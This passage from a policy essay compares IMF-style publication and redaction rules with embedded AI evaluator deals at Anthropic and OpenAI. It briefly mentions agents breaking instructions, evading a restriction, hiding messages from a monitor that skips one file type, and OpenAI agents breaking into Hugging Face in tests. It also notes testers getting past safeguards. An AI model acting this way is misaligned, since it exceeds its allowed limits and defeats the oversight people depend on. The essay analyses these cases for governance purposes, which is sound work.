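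On balance, governments are the better main source, because developers are legally required to give them at least some of the evidence. The best place to start is probably Brussels, where an authority already has the power to demand evidence and a scientific panel helps it use that power. Direct agreements with developers could fill in details, particularly after an incident. For evidence on unreleased models, the panel would still need the American and Chinese governments to cooperate.

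### Proposals that borrow from finance

Several writers have suggested copying parts of financial regulation for AI, though they mostly had institutions other than the FSAP in mind. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran an AI company, called for "techno-prudential" policy, based on how the IMF, the Financial Stability Board and others watch for dangers to the whole financial system while trying not to stifle growth. They proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board to respond to AI risks that cross borders, and a separate scientific body, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to establish the facts. The proposal is strongest on the need to look beyond single companies, but it does not explain how the scientists would obtain private evidence.

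*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes something closer to an FSAP. An international organisation would certify countries' regulation of AI and leave the companies to national regulators. The proposal is partly modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews how well countries fight money laundering. Trager and colleagues argue that states would accept this more readily than foreign inspection of their companies. Member countries could also put pressure on uncertified countries in a way the IMF cannot, by refusing to buy products made with their AI or to sell them advanced chips. But this threat works poorly against a country that makes the chips or the best models itself.

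In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Wills argues that officials should supervise frontier developers as they supervise banks, with continuing access to non-public information, because the technology changes too fast for fixed rules alone. If countries did this, a panel would have national supervisors to work with, as an FSAP team already does. It makes sense to set up these supervisors before, or at least alongside, an international review of them.

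In its report and brief, the UN panel looks for models in medicines, aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity rather than finance. Those fields have stronger traditions of investigating accidents, but finance has more experience of examining private companies' secrets across borders while those companies are still in business.

### Trade secrets, security and national champions

A developer would first object that its competitors could learn how it builds its models. This is a good reason to withhold training methods and source code, but a panel rarely needs either. It can ask whether a model completed a dangerous task, or how often agents broke their instructions, without learning how the developer built them. However, a record of an agent's behaviour during training may reveal the training method, and honesty tests that examine a model's internals need deep access to it. In those cases,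 the developer or a government tester could run the analysis on its own computers and give the panel the result, which the panel would have to take partly on trust.

Security is a stronger objection. Leaked bank figures soon go out of date, and a central bank can lend to a bank that faces a run. But nobody can recall a leaked, working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, and the method may also work on later models and on copies that people have already downloaded. A panel would do best not to hold such methods at all. It can report that testers got around a model's safeguards, how long it took them, and whether the developer has since fixed the problem without having the instructions.

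The hardest objection to answer is that governments will protect their own companies. Governments want their developers to win, and some depend on them for defence work. In its own report, the UN panel expects national security to restrict access to the most powerful models. The FSAP's record gives no reason to expect better, since the United States refused to be assessed before the financial crisis and China withheld loan data. A government that joined an AI review could be as selective as China, sharing plenty of results on released models but nothing on the one its leading developer was about to finish.

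The next formal chance to change the UN panel's terms will come when the General Assembly reviews its wider agreement on digital policy, in the session that begins in September 2027. Governments could then let the panel receive confidential evidence and require it to adopt rules for protecting that evidence, but they are much less likely to require anyone to supply it.

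## What publication rule an AI science panel could adopt

A panel that obtained confidential evidence would need to settle in advance who could stop it from publishing its findings. At the IMF, the country under review decides whether a report is published, and the IMF decides which passages to delete. The outside evaluators who now work inside AI companies decide for themselves whether to publish, but the company has a large say in what they must leave out.

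### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, much the same access to its internal tools as an employee has. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious users and some, such as figures on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR studies this material and publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still make METR redact certain sensitive findings, though this power is meant to be narrow, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

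OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements for four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their tasks are more limited. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of the promise.

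Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the terms most clearly. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI approves each member of the team, decides on every request for further access, and sees the report before release. It can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish results on such models.

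Transluce controls the rest of the text and takes no payment from OpenAI. It can tell readers which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the redactions affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings and hears disputes. Like the IMF's Executive Board, the committee sees material withheld from the public. But it belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, and the agreement does not give the full text to any government.

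Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly as an essential part of the deal. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

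The ban on removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable is useful but weak. A company can usually find another reason to call a passage confidential, and an evaluator can rarely prove the real motive. The IMF's deletion tests avoid this problem because they concern the passage itself and the effects of publishing it.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR has already worked under similar terms. Its staff spent eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held some 15 interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified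 tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information". METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The work began two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team, so less evidence may be redacted from later reports.

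The unredacted numbers leave much uncertain. Using Anthropic's version of a public index of model capabilities, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts might well interpret that evidence differently, but they have no way to examine it.

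The redactions did not stop METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In a May review, METR (2026) had found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey.

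METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two, called that estimate more likely too high than too low, and conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore defensible but misleading, and readers learned this only because an outsider had read both versions.

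Redactions seem to have mattered less when evaluators had less access. After METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed what METR had left out of its report: details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. None of these omissions affected the conclusions. In October 2025 METR likewise found Anthropic's redactions in a risk report justified on balance. An evaluator that runs its own tests can publish most of what it finds, but one that studies a company's internal records depends on evidence the company has good reasons to keep secret. Better access may therefore make conclusions more reliable but harder for others to check.

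### Five possible rules

Suppose a panel has finished a report on one developer's models, and the report relies partly on unpublished evidence. The holder is the developer or public authority that supplied that evidence.

| Rule | Would the holder still supply evidence? | Could it hide bad news? | Would the public know that something was withheld? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The state must consent | Governments probably would; developers only if they trusted their government or had to | Yes, the whole report | Only if the panel announced refusals |
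| 2. The developer must consent | Developers would be most willing under this rule | Yes, the whole report | Only if the panel announced refusals |
| 3. Silence counts as consent, and the panel announces any refusal | Probably almost as willingly | Yes, but it would have to refuse in public | Yes, though not what the report found |
| 4. No veto, and redactions only under fixed tests | Less willingly, especially at first | Only details that met a test | Yes, if the panel marked each redaction |
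| 5. A public summary, and a confidential annex for governments | It depends on which governments would receive the annex | The evidence, and the conclusions too if the summary was too mild | They would know of the annex, but not whether the summary was faithful to it |

**State consent** is the closest copy of the IMF's rule, but it raises a problem that the IMF does not have. In an FSAP, the country under review supplies the data on its own banks. In AI, the EU might supply evidence on a Chinese or American developer. If the developer's home government had to consent to publication, it could suppress evidence that the EU had obtained under European law. It would be better to require the consent of the authority that supplied the evidence, and only for the passages that rely on it.

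**Developer consent** would lead companies to volunteer the most evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used a milder version. Four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out before answering, and to private information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and, after each had approved which of its private information could be disclosed, a single public report. Competing companies will evidently share a good deal if they control which private information is published. Developer consent would also let them block the conclusions, and the panel would be most likely to lose the reports that mattered most.

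**Non-objection** would probably do less for an AI panel than for the IMF. It mainly gets reports published when officials are slow or undecided, and a developer with a legal department is unlikely to accidentally miss the deadline to object. Most of the benefit would come from the public notice, which could say, "The panel completed its report on this developer on March 1. The developer has objected to publication." If the notice also gave the report's subject and the developer's reason, readers could judge the refusal better than they can judge a country's refusal from an IMF factual statement.

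**Redaction without a veto** is the option closest to current practice. The large difference is that the panel would apply the tests itself, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can now seek to remove almost anything the evaluator learned from them. The developer would propose redactions and give reasons, the panel would decide within a fixed time, and an agreed referee would settle disputes. Nobody has shown that developers would accept this. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions, but it kept control of the evidence during the acceleration study, and it may value that control more.

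A panel could make this rule more acceptable by promising to withhold disputed passages until the referee decides. In return, it should have the same right METR has to tell readers whether a conclusion depends on information they cannot see.

**A confidential annex** would let some governments see more than the public. Sending it to all 193 UN members would be reckless, because one leak could spread a dangerous method everywhere, and an American developer would not want its test records to reach Beijing. It would be safer to send the annex only to governments that had signed a confidentiality agreement or had supplied similar evidence themselves, and this would give countries a reason to contribute. It would also make the panel less international, because most governments would see only the public summary.

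*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to keep annexes small. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgments whose basis is hidden. A bank analyst who reads that a capital ratio fell to 5 percent knows roughly how the IMF calculated it, but a scientist who reads that the risk of sabotage is "low" doesn't know how that judgment was reached. Researchers also cannot improve the method without seeing it applied.

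Heavy disclosure also has a drawback. In a preliminary proposal on what companies should share, METR acknowledged that disclosure could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, according to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur. METR suggested disclosing some material only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. A small annex for dangerous details fits this advice. But Anthropic's August report shows that a private version can be more candid than the public one, so the annex's readers should be free to object publicly if the public summary is too mild.

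### Two deletion tests for AI

The IMF's two deletion tests, for market-sensitive material and for a government's unannounced plans, each have a reasonable counterpart in AI. A panel could redact **dangerous details** if all three of these conditions held:

- The information is not already public.
- It would help someone cause serious harm with a model that people can use now or soon will, or get around a safeguard that is still in place.
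- It is specific enough for a reader to act on.

It could redact **a developer's methods or plans** if:

- The information is not already public.
- It consists of operational details of how the developer builds a model or intends to release one.
- Disclosing those details would, in itself, let a competitor copy the work or seriously undermine the plan.

The panel's own conclusions could never be redacted, and neither embarrassment nor the risk of a lawsuit would justify a redaction. The panel would mark every redaction and state which test it met. Outsiders could then assess the redactions in a limited way. METR (2026) did this with fuller access in March, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR had the unredacted text, and its criteria included the general scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the company's published reasons for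 them.

The invented sentences below show how the tests would work.

| Sentence in the draft report | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| With its safeguards off, the model solved 70 percent of a set of expert problems in virology. | Publish | Readers learn that a danger exists but not how to exploit it |
| The testers got past the safeguards by typing the following text. | Redact the text | It would work for anyone until the developer fixed the weakness |
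| The developer's unreleased model completes twice as many research tasks as its best public one. | Publish | A competitor could not copy the model from this result |
| Most of the gain came from a new way of grading the model's work during training, described below. | Redact the description | It is a method that a competitor could copy |
| Staff saw that agents were evading a restriction and let the run continue for nine days. | Publish | It is embarrassing but meets neither test |
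| The monitoring system missed the agents' messages because it does not read one type of file. | Redact the cause until the developer fixes it | An intruder or another agent could use the same gap |

Publishing the dangerous-capability result is risky even without instructions, because a would-be attacker can learn from the first sentence which model to choose. If the developer controls access to the model, a short delay gives it enough time to strengthen the safeguards before the report comes out. Waiting achieves little if people have already downloaded the model's weights, because nobody can recall them. The panel should probably still publish, because hospitals, laboratories and governments also need to know, but it could leave out which tasks the model did best.

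Developers would fight hardest over unreleased models. Anthropic could argue that the third sentence fails to protect it, because knowing that a large gain is possible encourages competitors to look for it even without knowing the method. The argument has some merit, since a laboratory will spend more on an approach it knows can succeed. But it would justify hiding almost any sign of rapid progress, which governments most need to know about. A fair compromise would be to publish a range immediately, such as "between one and a half and three times as many", and the exact figure when the developer releases the model or after six months, whichever comes first.

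By comparison, OpenAI's agreement with Transluce keeps all results on internal-only models out of the published report, even those that reveal no method. A model can do harm before its release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests. Anthropic's terms were more flexible, because they let METR publish its conclusion about the pace of research. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the evidence that Anthropic removed would have met the second test. Details of how Anthropic divides its computing power between projects might have met it, but a chart of rising scores probably would not have.

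For the safety failure, the panel would have to separate what went wrong from how to repeat it. A developer could argue that the two belong together and try to remove both. If the panel followed the IMF's practice of deleting no more than necessary, it would publish that the monitoring system failed and for how long, and withhold only the type of file. It could also have each redaction expire after, say, six months unless the developer showed that the reason still applied, so that a company couldn't keep a weakness secret by never fixing it.

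### Anonymity among a few developers

A panel might hope to avoid these disputes by publishing only averages. With so few leading developers, averages protect them poorly.

Suppose three developers take the same test of dangerous capabilities, and the panel publishes only their mean score, 60 out of 100. The three scores must add up to 180. Two of the developers, who scored 40 and 55, compare notes. Their scores add up to 95, so the third developer must have scored 85:

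3 × 60 − (40 + 55) = 85

Rounding the mean barely hides the third score, since a true mean between 59.5 and 60.5 puts that score between 83.5 and 86.5. Even without a partner, the developer that scored 40 can work out that neither competitor scored below 40, because their two scores add up to 140 and neither can exceed 100.

The IMF's three-bank rule in Portugal fails in the same way if two of the banks cooperate. With ten developers, nine would have to cooperate to work out the tenth's exact score, which is much less likely. But frontier AI has little more than a handful of leading companies, and staff who move between them may remember the scores.

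Publishing a mean after each round can reveal one developer's score to every reader. Suppose three developers have a mean score of 60. In the next round a fourth developer joins, the other three submit the same models with the same results, and the mean rises to 65. Readers can then calculate that the newcomer scored 4 × 65 − 3 × 60 = 80. The panel could prevent this by waiting until several developers had joined before publishing a new mean, or by publishing broad bands instead of means.

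The average also hides whether any model is dangerous, which is what readers most need to know. If the panel considers a score above 80 dangerous, a mean of 60 sounds reassuring even when one model has scored above 80. The panel could instead report that one of the three developers had a model score above 80. The two developers with low scores could still work out which one it was, but not its exact score. The public would learn that a dangerous model exists, but not which model to avoid.

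A simpler solution is to name the developer. The IMF hides banks' names largely to avoid causing runs. An AI developer that is named may lose customers, but naming it does not make its model more dangerous, except where the name helps an attacker choose a target. The panel should therefore treat anonymity as an exception, even though it is a sensible default for banks.

### The veto problem

A publication rule that depends on consent is weak when a few companies hold most of the evidence. The IMF's other reports lose little of their value when one small country refuses to publish its FSSA, but if the developer with the most capable model refuses, a panel loses its most important report, and reports on competitors cannot replace it. Allowing redactions but no veto solves only part of this problem, because a developer can still refuse to supply evidence for the next report.

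*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes this argument against the embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges replied that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's social ties to AI companies would disqualify an accountant from auditing them. The criticism of METR's authority is correct, because Anthropic could presumably send the evaluators home after a bad report, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor.

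Those who favour publication by consent can reply that refusing will count against a developer if publication is the normal outcome and the panel returns every year. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 75, 60, 45 and 30, where higher is safer. Readers know the five scores but not which developer has which. If all five refuse to publish, readers assume each has the average score, 60, so the developers with 90 and 75 gain by publishing. The average of the other three is then 45, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The average of the last two is 37.5, so the developer with 45 also publishes. Readers can then infer that the one remaining developer scored 30.

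In practice, the process can stop early if a developer says it refused for security reasons, because readers cannot easily tell whether this is true. Fixed redaction tests would weaken that excuse, because the developer could have had dangerous details removed. The process also depends on customers and governments caring about the result. Some investors may even welcome a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities, since it suggests the developer has a strong product.

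The record so far modestly supports the reply. After METR's critical review in May, Anthropic kept working with METR and gave it more access in October. But Anthropic wants a reputation for safety, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how a developer without that aim would act. OpenAI's case is less encouraging, because the company offered less than its chief executive had promised and so far seems to have suffered little more than criticism. But it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027, which would better test whether repeated dealings lead to more openness.

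Several pressures on IMF members have no real equivalent in AI. Developers have no treaty duty to talk to a panel, the panel has no loans to offer or refuse, and few countries would face the scrutiny they asked of others. Most governments also have to sell bonds regularly on public markets, where investors may take secrecy as a sign of trouble, whereas developers can raise money privately and show their investors the evidence in confidence.

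The FSB's political pledge has a partial counterpart in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic has signed and in which companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, the promise covers evaluators in general, so a company could keep it without dealing with an international panel. Governments could add pressure, for instance by buying AI services only from developers that accept the panel's publication rule.

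Until they do, the panel should choose its rule according to how it gets the evidence. If a law has already compelled the developer to give the evidence to an authority that can share it, the panel could insist on redaction under fixed tests, with no veto for the developer. It should ask volunteers for the same terms, but accept non-objection with a public notice from a developer that would otherwise supply nothing. The panel should settle the rule before it sees any evidence, because a developer that already knows its results are bad will bargain harder.
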